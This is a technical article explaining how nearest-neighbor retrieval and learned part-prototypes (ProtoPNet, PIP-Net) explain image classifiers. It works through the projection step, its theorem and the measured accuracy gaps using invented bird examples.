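# Retrieved training cases and learned part-prototypes as explanations of image classifiers

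## How retrieved cases and part-prototypes explain a classification

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might assign a photograph of a bird to one of 200 species. Most image classifiers today are neural networks that return a label with a score for each class, but this output gives a person little to check. Example-based explanation also shows the person training images, or pieces of them, that the model scores as similar to the new image.

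The two main versions differ in the explanation unit, the single item a person sees as a reason. In the first, the unit is a retrieved case, a whole, unmodified training image that the program fetches because the network represents it and the input similarly. In the second, the unit is a small image patch that stands for a part-prototype, a vector that the network learns in training and compares with every region of an input. A birdwatcher using the first version might see five photographs of woodpeckers. The second version might show a cut-out of a red nape next to the matching spot on the new photograph, then a barred wing next to another spot.

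### Embeddings, latent patches and distance

Both methods compare embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents an image or a piece of one, rather than raw pixels. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (one that slides the same small filters across the whole picture), produces embeddings of both the image and its pieces in a single pass. From a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, its last convolutional stage produces a 7 by 7 grid of cells, called latent patches, with 2,048 numbers in each. The average of the 49 patches is the embedding of the whole image, also 2,048 numbers long. It retains information about what the network found but not where. A latent patch keeps its place on the grid, which nominally corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, although its numbers also depend on pixels outside that square.

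Two measures of closeness recur. Cosine similarity, $s$, depends only on the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. Squared Euclidean distance, $d^2$, is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. For vectors of length 1, $d^2 = 2 - 2s$, so both measures rank candidates the same way. Otherwise their rankings can differ, because a vector's length affects $d^2$ but not $s$.

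The retrieved cases and the classification both depend on the quality of the embedding. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested a nearest-neighbor classifier on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It classified 54.72% of the test birds correctly with embeddings from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects and animals, and 85.46% with embeddings from a ResNet-50 trained on the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist. The stored birds were the same both times, and only the embeddings differed. Embeddings have improved a good deal since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 92.4% on CUB for a single linear layer on top of a frozen network trained without labels.

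### From a query to retrieved cases

A nearest-neighbor classifier needs little preparation beyond running every training image through the network once and storing the embeddings with their labels. When a new image (the query) arrives, the classifier embeds it in the same way, finds the $k$ closest stored embeddings, predicts a class by a vote among their labels, and shows some of the corresponding training images.

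The search can be exact or approximate. *CheXtriev* (2026), a retrieval system for chest X-rays, uses a flat index, which compares the query with every stored embedding, so the first radiograph it returns is the nearest one. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket and searches only the vectors that share a bucket with the query. Hashing is faster on large collections but sometimes misses the true nearest neighbor.

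For the vote, the simplest rule gives each neighbor the weight $1/k$ and takes the most common label, as *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does. The more usual rule in research on embeddings lets closer neighbors count for more. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (2018) the total for class $c$ is

$$w_c = \sum_{i \in N_k} \exp(s_i/\tau)\,\mathbf{1}(c_i = c),$$

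where $N_k$ is the set of $k$ nearest neighbors, $s_i$ the cosine similarity of neighbor $i$ to the query, $c_i$ its label, and $\tau$ a "temperature" that sets how fast a neighbor's influence falls off with distance. That work used $\tau = 0.07$ and $k = 200$. The temperature has stuck. *Growing to See* (2026) still uses 0.07, following the DINOv3 evaluation code, and reports the best result among $k$ = 10, 20, 100 and 200. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) votes the same way on ImageNet but lets the single nearest image decide on several more specialized collections, among them iNaturalist.

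The training images shown to a person may differ from those used in the vote. The system of Nguyen and colleagues classifies an image by a vote among 20 neighbors, but shows the person at most five, all from the winning class. Neighbors with other labels affect only the confidence figure the person sees, which is the share of the 20 that agree with the prediction. *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (2024) instead shows the three closest training images, to help people find wrong labels in a dataset. Someone who sees only supporting cases learns what a member of the predicted class looks like to the network, but less about how close the decision was.

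Papernot and McDaniel extended the idea from the last layer to every layer, looking up 75 neighbors at each. For each candidate label, their classifier counts the neighbors across all layers that have a different label. It compares that count with the counts for held-out labeled images and picks the label whose count is least unusual. Accuracy was close to the ordinary network's, at 99.1% against 99.2% on handwritten digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on house numbers, and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs. A person can look at the neighbors from each layer to see roughly where in the network a mistake began.

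An invented bird will make the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a photograph could show species A or species B, and its five nearest training images have these labels and similarities:

| Neighbor | Label | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 |
| 2 | A | 0.86 |
| 3 | B | 0.85 |
| 4 | A | 0.80 |
| 5 | B | 0.79 |

A majority vote favors A three to two. If each neighbor's vote is weighted by its similarity, A gets 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.80 = 2.56 out of a total of 4.20, or 61%. This is close to its 60% share of the unweighted vote because the five similarities are nearly equal. The exponential rule with temperature 0.07 amplifies the small differences, so the first neighbor weighs almost five times as much as the last and A's share rises to 72%. All three rules choose A and can be presented with the same five photographs, so a person cannot tell from the photographs alone which rule produced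 the label.

### From a feature map to part-prototypes

The part-based method began with ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced and tested on the CUB bird photographs. ProtoPNet keeps the grid of features that the neighbor method averages into a single vector. A convolutional network followed by two small extra layers turns the photograph into a feature map of 7 by 7 latent patches, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The next layer holds 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch.

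For each prototype the network computes the squared distance to all 49 latent patches and turns each distance into a similarity score:

$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents numerical overflow when a patch coincides with a prototype (*This Looks Like Those*, 2023). In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) rewrite the expression as $\log(1/(d^2+\varepsilon) + 1)$, which is very nearly equal and easier to read as the inverse of the squared distance, compressed by a logarithm. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, a perfect match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a very distant patch scores close to 0. The curve is steep near zero distance, so a close match scores far more than several mediocre ones.

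Next the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype (max-pooling). This score measures whether something like the prototype occurs anywhere in the picture. Carmichael and colleagues take the smallest distance first and then convert it to a score, which gives the same result because the score always falls as distance grows. A last layer multiplies each prototype's score by a weight for each class and adds up the results, and a softmax turns the class totals into probabilities. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) describes the whole family as using patches, a maximum similarity per prototype, and then a linear layer.

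The explanation follows the same steps. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a prototype of the red-bellied woodpecker matches the head of a bird of that species with a score of 6.499, and another matches its wing with 4.392. For each prototype, the person sees a patch from a training photograph, a box around the matching region of the new photograph, the score, and the weight that turns the score into points for the species. To draw the box, the program enlarges the 7 by 7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and encloses the highest 5% of values.

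Now the invented bird again. Let each species have three prototypes (fewer than the ten of the real system, to keep the sums short), and let each prototype count with weight 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. The closest latent patch in the photograph lies at these squared distances:

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 1.47 |
| A3 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
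| B1 | 0.30 | 1.47 |
| B2 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| B3 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Species A totals about 4.56 and species B about 3.26, so A wins again, with a softmax probability of 79%. Most of the 1.30 lead comes from A1, which outscores the best prototype of B by 0.93. A2 outscores B2 by 0.37, and the third pair is tied. The scoring sheet makes it easy to see that A1 is the main reason the model preferred A.

Later work has improved most clearly on the formula's Euclidean distance. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues replaced it with cosine similarity in five architectures of this family and got better accuracy in all five. According to their *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026), ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB rose from 69.2% to 78.6% with one base network (DenseNet-161) and from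 84.5% to 86.5% with another (ResNet-50). Scaling all vectors to length 1 while keeping the Euclidean formula recovered most of the gain, so vector length seems to be the main problem. The larger gain may partly reflect shorter training, because the epochs were a tenth as long as in the original work and, according to the appendix, long training probably helped the Euclidean version.

### How training shapes the prototypes

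ProtoPNet learns from photographs labeled only with species names, with no labels for parts such as heads or wings. Its training has three stages, which can be repeated.

In the first stage, gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together while the last layer stays fixed. A prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, so resemblance to a prototype of species B counts as evidence against A. The quantity to minimize is the ordinary classification loss plus two further terms, each with a coefficient that sets its importance:

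$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $y_i$ is the class of image $i$, $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes of that class, and $z$ runs over the latent patches of the image. The cluster loss (Clst) is small when every image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation loss (Sep) has a minus sign, so it falls as the nearest prototype of any other class moves away from the image's patches. If the invented bird were a training image of species A, it would contribute 0.10 to the first sum, from A1, and −0.30 to the second, from B1. Training would bring A1 and its nearest patch closer together and move B1 and its nearest patch farther apart.

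These two losses reward prototypes that occur in one class and are rare in the others, whether or not they show a recognizable body part. If gulls were the only birds shown over water, a patch of seawater behind them would satisfy both losses. Chen and colleagues found prototypes that corresponded to background, usually with nearest training patches from a mixture of classes, and pruned them automatically. Their pruning would not remove a seawater prototype that fired only on gulls. A person assigns a name such as "the head of a clay colored sparrow" to a prototype after looking at the patch.

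The second stage is projection. It replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from any training image of the same class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \lVert z - p_j \rVert,$$

where $Z_j$ holds all latent patches of all training images in the class of $p_j$. After this step each prototype has a source image, and the program can show a piece of that image as its picture. The move also changes the numbers the model computes with, sometimes slightly and sometimes not.

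The third stage trains only the last layer. A penalty on the weights between prototypes and classes they do not belong to drives those weights from −0.5 toward zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted few explanations of the form "it is species A because it does not look like species B". For the invented bird, A would lead by 1.95 (2.93 to 0.98) under the starting weights and by the 1.30 found above once the cross-class weights reach zero. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype models, describes the last layer's weights as constrained to be positive, but the original work only penalizes the negative ones, and a few can remain.

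Current practice keeps the three stages but repeats them. The schedule in *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* starts with a short warm-up that trains only the prototypes and the small added layers, followed by joint training and a first projection. It then cycles through last-layer training, joint training and projection until the model stops improving.

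From the start, neither kind of explanation has required giving up much accuracy. On cropped CUB photographs, ProtoPNet scored between 76.1% and 80.2%, depending on the base network. This was at most 3.5 percentage points below the same network without prototypes, and with two older base networks ProtoPNet scored higher. The neighbor vote of Nguyen and colleagues scored 85.46% on CUB, against 85.83% for its own baseline. These figures come from different base networks and different training, so they can't be used to rank the two methods.

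### Real or learned, whole or part

A forerunner of ProtoPNet showed its prototypes as whole images. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. For handwritten digits, the code had 40 numbers. The model learned 15 prototype vectors of the same length and classified a digit by its distances to all of them. One loss term pulled every prototype toward some training image, and another pulled every training image toward some prototype. The decoder turned each prototype into an image, and these images mostly looked like real digits. The model's accuracy was 99.22%, on par with an ordinary network.

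Decoded prototypes do not reproduce any image in the training set. When a model was trained to identify the viewing angle of rendered cars, its decoded prototypes all had the same average color, because color did not matter for the task. This is arguably informative, since it shows what the model ignores. But Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic images when the training data are natural photographs. They avoided this problem by projecting each prototype onto a patch of a real training image, which can then be shown in place of a decoded one.

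So ProtoPNet differs from its forerunner in two respects at once. It compares parts where the older model compared whole images, and it shows real material where the older model showed drawings. The two choices are separable, and every combination exists:

| | The vector comes from a real training image | Training or averaging produces the vector |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole image** | The neighbor vote; Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | Prototypes decoded into digits; class averages |
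| **Part of an image** | EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr | ProtoPNet before projection; ProtoPFormer |

Class averages are the simplest example in the top right cell. *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (2025) averages the embeddings of all training images of a skin condition and gives a new image the label of the nearest average. The average works for classification, but it doesn't correspond to any patient's photograph.

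The lower left cell, which is less familiar, contains two classifiers from Nguyen and colleagues. Both take the 50 nearest training images from an ordinary neighbor search and re-rank them by comparing patches. EMD-Corr treats the match between two images as a transport problem (it is named for the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to turn one pile of earth into another) and keeps the five pairs of patches that carry the most flow. CHM-Corr first finds a partner in the training image for each of the query's 49 patches, then sums the cosine similarities of the five best pairs among the patches it identifies as important. Both then classify the query by a vote among the top 20 images. The person sees whole training photographs with five patches marked on each. Neither classifier uses prototypes. In one example, the plain neighbor vote labels an ibex against a blue sky as a parachute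 because the nearest training images are mostly sky, while CHM-Corr labels it correctly by matching the animal.

The lower right cell contains models that learn part-prototypes but never project them onto a patch. Carmichael and colleagues list four, including ProtoPFormer, which is built on a vision transformer. They note that the usual reason given for omitting projection is that it lowers accuracy. *ProtoSolo* (2025), whose explanations each use one prototype, tests its model with and without projection.

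Projection moves a model from the right-hand column toward the left. It also works for whole images. *ProtoSSL* (2026) learns prototypes without labels, assigns them to labels afterwards, and then replaces each one with the embedding of the most similar whole training case that has the same label. A projected prototype's numbers come from an actual image, but training still determines which image. In CUB, each species has about 30 training photographs, which give about 1,470 latent patches. Projection selects at most ten of these patches per species, and the model uses the same ones for every future bird. The neighbor vote instead selects from all 5,994 training images again for each query.

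## What changes when a learned prototype is replaced by a training patch

Gradient descent puts each prototype wherever the training losses are lowest, and usually no training patch lies at exactly that point. The difference between the learned vector and the training patch that represents it is the projection gap. Projection moves the prototype onto the patch, so the picture matches the vector exactly, but this changes the model slightly and may change how it classifies some photographs. Without projection, the model is unchanged, but the patch a person sees is only close to the vector the model uses.

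### Distance and effect on the scores

Projection replaces a learned prototype $b$ with a training patch $a$. The size of this change can be measured by the distance $\lVert a - b\rVert$, which is one number per prototype, or by the resulting change in a class score, which differs from photograph to photograph. The distance is easier to compute, but only the change in scores can alter a prediction.

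Moving a prototype a short distance can change a score a lot because ProtoPNet's similarity curve is steep near zero distance. If we ignore the tiny constant $\varepsilon$, the score changes with squared distance at the rate $-1/(d^2(d^2+1))$. This rate is about −9.1 at a squared distance of 0.10 and −0.5 at a squared distance of 1, so the same small increase in squared distance lowers the score of a close match about 18 times as much as that of a mediocre one.

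The direction in which projection moves a prototype also matters, because moves of the same length can raise or lower the score. Prototype A1 of the invented bird lies at a distance of 0.32 from the photograph's nearest patch, a squared distance of 0.10. If projection moves it 0.23 straight away from that patch, the squared distance rises to 0.30 and the score falls from 2.40 to 1.47. A move of the same length at right angles lowers the score to 2.02, and a move straight toward the patch raises it to 4.93.

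The bird's lead can survive one bad move and not a second:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | 2.40 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 4.56 | 3.26 |
| A1 goes from 0.10 to 0.30 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 3.63 | 3.26 |
| A2 also goes from 0.30 to 0.60 | 1.47 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 3.14 | 3.26 |

After the first move, the model still predicts A, but A's probability falls from 79% to 59%. After the second, it predicts B, although the photograph is the same and neither prototype had to move by more than 0.23. The example keeps B's prototypes fixed, but in a real model they would move too, which could restore A's lead or reduce it further.

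### The projection theorem

Chen and colleagues proved that projection cannot change a prediction if the prototypes move little and the model was confident beforehand. Take a photograph that the model classifies correctly before projection. For each prototype, let $d$ be the distance to the photograph's nearest latent patch and $g = \lVert a - b\rVert$ the length of the move. The theorem assumes that some number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 satisfies the following conditions:

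- The patch of the photograph that was nearest to the prototype is still the nearest after the move.
- For prototypes of the correct class, $g \le (\sqrt{1+\delta} - 1)\,d$ and $d \le \sqrt{1-\delta}$.
- For prototypes of every other class, $g \le \theta d - \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\theta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta} - 1$ and $1 - 1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, $m$, and each prototype has weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the others.

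Then the score of the correct class can fall by at most

$$\Delta = m \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and the score of any other class can rise by at most the same amount. If the two highest class scores were at least $2\Delta$ apart, the prediction stands.

The proof rests on the triangle inequality. For a prototype of the correct class, the new distance $d'$ is at most $d + g$, hence at most $\sqrt{1+\delta}\,d$. The loss of score splits into two terms:

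$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d'^2+1} + \log\frac{d'^2+\varepsilon}{d^2+\varepsilon}.$$

The first term is at most $\log(2-\delta)$, because $d^2 \le 1-\delta$ limits its numerator and its denominator is at least 1. The second is at most $\log(1+\delta)$, because the squared distance has grown by at most a factor of $1+\delta$. Summing these bounds over $m$ prototypes gives $\Delta$. For the other classes, the inequality instead keeps $d'$ from shrinking below $d/\sqrt{2-\delta}$, which gives the same two factors.

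The published bound is loose. With ten prototypes per class, $\Delta$ lies between 6.9 and 8.1 whatever the value of $\delta$, even when the prototypes hardly move, so the guarantee applies only to photographs with a lead of about 14 points or more. A small change to the argument tightens the bound. A score falls only when $d'$ exceeds $d$, and the first of the two terms is then negative and can be dropped. The correct class therefore loses at most $m\log(1+\delta)$, which is 0.95 instead of 7.4 for $\delta = 0.1$ and ten prototypes. Similar reasoning limits the rise of any other class to about 1.0, so a lead of about 2 points is enough, compared with 14.7 under the original bound.

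The assumptions are a bigger problem than the constant. Under the two conditions on the correct class, a prototype can move by at most about 0.17, whatever $\delta$ is. Every prototype of the correct species must also have a patch within a squared distance of less than 1. A photograph in which a branch hides the belly can fail this condition before any prototype moves. The invented bird fails it because A3's squared distance is exactly 1.00. A1 and A2 also move too far, since the theorem requires a squared distance to grow by less than a factor of two, and A1's triples while A2's doubles. The theorem doesn't cover this bird, so the flipped prediction doesn't contradict it.

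The other assumptions matter less. If a prototype of the correct class has a different nearest patch after it moves, its score can only be higher than the bound allows for. The assumption that the nearest patch stays the same matters for the other classes, because a prototype of B might match another part of the photograph unexpectedly well after it moves. The theorem also assumes weights of 1 within a class and 0 across classes. At the first projection every cross-class weight is −0.5, which multiplies every lead by 1.5 and leaves the ranking unchanged. After last-layer training the weights are no longer equal, and a prototype with a large weight can change a class score by more than the theorem permits.

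### Measured gaps and accuracies

Chen and colleagues' main article reports accuracy only for finished models, not for models just before projection. *ProtoSolo* reports both a comparison of accuracy and the gap between prototypes and patches. It trained ProtoPNet without projection, then compared each prototype with its nearest training patch. On the CUB birds, the cosine similarity was high, at 0.93, but the Euclidean distance was 1.36. A patch that far away scores only 0.43 on ProtoPNet's scale, where a perfect match scores 9.21. That distance is also eight times the longest move that the theorem allows for the correct class. On Stanford Cars, which has photographs of 196 car models, the distance was 1.16.

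The accuracies with and without projection, in percent, were:

| Model | Images | With projection | Without projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | CUB | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| ProtoPNet | Stanford Cars | 86.1 | 89.9 |
| ProtoSolo | CUB | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| ProtoSolo | Stanford Cars | 89.1 | 89.5 |

Projection lowered accuracy in every row, usually by less than one point. The exception is the 3.8-point loss for ProtoPNet on cars, and there is reason to doubt it. The 79.2% for ProtoPNet on birds matches, down to the ±0.1, the figure that Chen and colleagues published for a ResNet-34, while *ProtoSolo* reports using a ResNet-50 for its own experiments. If the projected figures come from earlier publications, the two columns may differ in base network as well as in how the prototypes were treated. The ProtoSolo rows do not have this problem, but they are an easy case because that model's prototypes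 are single-channel maps of 49 numbers and ended training only 0.01 from their nearest training maps.

Taken at face value, the first row means that a large gap in distance can go with a small loss of accuracy. This is plausible because the theorem covers the worst case, in which every prototype of the right species moves away from the photograph and every rival moves closer. With ten prototypes per class, some moves will probably help and others hurt, and in many photographs the right species leads by enough that the net change won't alter the prediction.

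The immediate drop is probably larger early in training. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) introduced ProtoPNeXt, a software framework for building and tuning models of the ProtoPNet family. They observe that early projections may lower performance and that the effect settles over time, which makes the usual rule of stopping when accuracy levels off unreliable. Instead, they track the best validation accuracy in the epoch just before a projection and the best at a projection, and end training only after three projections in a row improve neither. They publish the rule and the final accuracies but not the accuracies before and at each projection, so the size of the early drops remains unknown. The finished models still perform well. With a ResNet-50, cosine similarity and automated tuning, the version they selected on held-out images classified 86.4% of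 uncropped CUB test photographs correctly.

ProtoPNeXt can also tune for prototype quality. Willard and colleagues score a model on how few prototypes it uses, how little its prototype activations change when they add noise to the image, and how consistently each prototype activates on the same body part. Consistency matters for projection because one patch represents a prototype well only if the prototype's other matches show the same thing. Tuning for accuracy and these scores together raised the average of the three scores by 2.8 to 15.9 points out of 100, while accuracy changed by −1.5 to +1.3 points.

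Projection can also make prototypes identical, because learned vectors that share a nearest patch are all replaced by it. *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* measured how many distinct prototypes were left at the end of training in the most accurate tenth of its models. For ProtoPNet on CUB with a ResNet-50, 29.1% remained with cosine similarity and 63.3% with Euclidean distance. A species that started with ten prototypes would end with about three in the cosine version. If A1 and A2 of the invented bird merged, they would give the same score on every photograph and act as one prototype with twice the weight. The cosine models were still more accurate, so the lost distinctions were probably of little use for classification.

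Designers can prevent prototypes from merging by requiring each one to come from a different training image, as in BRAIxProtoPNet++, one of the models described in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024). This widens the gap between some learned prototypes and the patches that replace them, since a prototype whose nearest patch lies in an image already used must move to a patch farther away.

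How well the embedding is clustered at the first projection also matters. The same appendix reports a ratio comparing how close prototypes were at that point to patches of their own class and to patches of other classes, where higher is better. The ratio was close to 1 in all settings with cosine similarity, but often between 0.5 and 0.7 with plain Euclidean distance. The better-clustered models generally ended up more accurate. Tight clusters should make projection less disruptive, because a prototype in the middle of a dense group of patches moves only a short distance, although the appendix does not report a separate test of that link.

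### Why retraining the last layer helps

The last-layer training that follows projection can recover some of the lost accuracy by adjusting the weights. If A1 now scores lower on most photographs of species A because its new position is off-center, a larger weight on A1 makes up for that. In the flipped example, raising A1's weight from 1 to 1.1 lifts A's total from 3.14 to 3.29, just above B's 3.26. This training problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum, and the weights it finds are at least as good for the training objective as the ones it started from.

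Retraining the last layer repairs only errors that follow a pattern. A1's weight is the same for every photograph, so if A1 now scores too low on some birds of species A and too high on others, no single value fixes both. The last layer also cannot separate two photographs that have the same similarity to every prototype. The retraining sample is slightly unrepresentative too, because each prototype's source image now contains a perfect match for it, and a new photograph almost never will. Up to ten of the about 30 training photographs per species are source images, so this may push the weights somewhat in the wrong direction.

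The order of the training stages also matters. If joint training resumes after projection, the next gradient step changes both the prototypes and the network that embeds their source images, so the prototypes no longer match those embeddings. Willard and colleagues therefore repeat the projection throughout training. In the finished model, a prototype's picture matches its vector only if nothing but last-layer training follows the final projection.

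### PIP-Net and pictures without projection

Projection is still the usual practice. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) treats it as the step that grounds abstract vectors in examples a person can check. A few models don't use it. Willard and colleagues point to *This Looks Like Those*, which represents each prototype as a ball instead of a point and accepts any training patch inside the ball as an equally good illustration of the prototype.

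Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, went further and removed the stored vectors, so there is nothing to project. Their prototypes are the channels of the network's last feature map, 768 of them with one base network (ConvNeXt-tiny) and 2,048 with another (ResNet-50). At each location a softmax across the channels turns the raw outputs into shares that add up to 1, and the share of channel $j$ serves as the probability that the patch shows prototype $j$. The network keeps the highest share of each channel over all locations as a presence score $p_j$, and the score of class $k$ is

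$$o_k = \sum_j w_{j,k}\, p_j, \qquad w_{j,k} \ge 0.$$

Since no weight is negative, a prototype can add evidence for a class but never subtract it. If an image matches no prototype, all class scores stay near zero and the model can abstain.

Training begins without class labels. The program makes two altered copies of each image, and an alignment loss pushes matching patches in the two copies toward the same channel. The loss is the average over locations of $-\log(z' \cdot z'')$, where $z'$ and $z''$ are the two lists of shares. It reaches zero only when both patches in every matching pair have their whole share in the same channel. Assigning every patch to one channel would also make this loss zero, so a second loss requires each channel to appear at least once in every batch of images. The program then trains the whole network on the labels. The network reached 84.3% accuracy on CUB with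 ConvNeXt and 82.0% with ResNet-50.

To show people what a PIP-Net channel stands for, Nauta and colleagues display the ten training patches on which it scores highest. These patches play no part in classifying a new photograph. PIP-Net computes its score from the new photograph alone, so replacing the ten patches with others would not change any score. The patches are relevant only because the channel was observed to score high on patches like them. With a projected ProtoPNet, by contrast, someone with access to the network could embed the displayed training image, extract the patch, measure its distance to the new photograph and reproduce the score in the explanation.

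That regularity can be weak for mid-range scores. The ten patches are the highest-scoring ones, but Nauta and colleagues count a prototype as part of an explanation from a score of 0.1 upward. A patch with a score of 0.2 may look quite unlike the examples shown next to it. The softmax also makes channels compete at each location, as *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, notes in describing PIP-Net. If there are only two channels, with raw outputs of 2 and 1, the first gets a share of 0.73. If the second output falls to −1, the first channel's share rises to 0.95 although its own output has not changed.

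Showing ten patches instead of a single projected one can reveal that a prototype responds to more than one kind of object. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with clip art in which two children are happy whenever a sun or a dog is present. A model could learn a single prototype for both. If projection tied that prototype to a dog, a person would not see that it also responds to suns. Ten patches would probably include both.

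For each prototype on CUB, Nauta and colleagues measured how many of the ten patches contained the center of the same annotated body part. The average share on training images was 0.44 for ProtoPNet and 0.63 for PIP-Net, both with a ResNet, and 0.92 for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt, so the base network mattered more than the switch from ProtoPNet to PIP-Net. Some prototypes whose patches show different body parts are still meaningful, such as one that responds to anything bright blue. Others are not, and *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users frequently come across prototypes that lack conceptual clarity.

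### Retrieved cases and the exceptions

A nearest-neighbor classifier has no projection gap because it doesn't learn prototype vectors that must later be matched to images. The same network embeds the query and the displayed training photograph, so the vote uses the similarity between the two photographs on the screen. The gap depends on whether the prototypes are learned, not on whether whole images are shown. CHM-Corr avoids it by comparing real patches with real patches, while ProtoSSL learns prototypes for whole cases and has to project them. A classifier avoids the gap only if it compares the query with the embedding of exactly what it displays, and some common engineering choices break that condition.

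With **approximate search**, the images shown usually still have exactly the influence the explanation gives them. Hashing may skip the true nearest neighbor, but the images it returns are real, and the program can compute their similarities exactly. The explanation is wrong to call them the nearest, however, and the missed neighbor can change the prediction. Suppose the search for the invented bird misses the first neighbor, an A with similarity 0.90, and the next in line is a B with 0.78. The majority vote changes from three to two for A to three to two for B, and the exponential rule also switches to B. A gap between the photograph and the computation appears only if the index stores compressed embeddings to save memory and ranks by those, because the compressed vector then stands in for the photograph, much like an unprojected prototype. Recomputing the final similarities from full embeddings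 removes the gap for the images that reach the vote.

**An index built with an older encoder** is much worse. Suppose the old network placed species A at (1, 0) and species B at (0, 1), and a retrained network places them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The new network is as good as the old one, since it has only rotated the space by a quarter turn. But a new photograph of species A now lands at (0, 1), where the index holds B, so the program reports a perfect match with species B. Smaller updates do less harm, and the damage is easy to measure by re-embedding a sample of stored images and comparing the results with the index. Joint training separates ProtoPNet's prototypes from their source images for the same reason. Re-embedding the whole collection fixes the problem, but while this takes very little computation for the 5,994 training photographs of CUB, it takes a lot for a hospital archive.

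With **averaged embeddings**, the gap between what the model stores and any real photograph is there by design. If a program averages the embeddings of a photograph and its mirror image, and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the average has a similarity of 0.97 to each, so the gap is small. It is larger when a program averages a whole class. For 30 photographs that all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, the average has a similarity of only 0.72 to each. A real photograph shown next to such an average illustrates it, as a patch illustrates an unprojected prototype, but the model never compared the query with that photograph.

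The displayed image can differ from the embedded crop even when all the vectors are exact. A common preparation step shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 by 224. The network therefore receives about 57% of a photograph in the usual 4:3 format. If the program displays the full photograph, a person may attribute the match to a feeder or a second bird near the edge, which the network never received. Displaying the crop instead removes this mismatch without reducing accuracy.

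## What a whole image shows and what a part shows

Even when a program shows exactly which images or patches the network compared, a person still has to work out how they are alike. Two photographs of woodpeckers can share a species, pose, lighting or background, and two patches of red feathers can share a color, texture or outline.

### The claim behind each unit

Retrieval compares whole images. When a training photograph is retrieved, the average of the query's 49 latent patches is closer to that photograph's average than to the averages of almost all the other training photographs. This ranking depends on the collection, so a photograph with a similarity of 0.90 might rank first in one collection and fiftieth in another. Because the comparison uses averages, it doesn't imply that any region of one photograph resembles any region of the other.

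A part-prototype supports a narrower claim, which Chen and colleagues phrase as "this part of the image looks like that prototypical part". More exactly, some latent patch in the query lies at a certain distance from the prototype. Because the network keeps only the best match, the score doesn't depend on where the match lies, how often the part occurs or what surrounds it.

A part of an image can match a prototype without the whole image matching a training photograph, and vice versa. If leaves hide all of a bird except its red nape, the nape may closely match a prototype while the nearest whole photographs show mostly leaves. If a different species sits on the same post in the same light, the whole photographs may be similar even though no distinctive part matches.

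### What a whole photograph leaves open

A photograph of species A facing left on a reed, with open water behind it, might have five nearest training photographs that all show the same species, pose and setting. They all support the prediction, but they would look the same whether the network had relied on the plumage, the pose or the water. A network that relied on the water would probably misclassify the same bird on a lawn.

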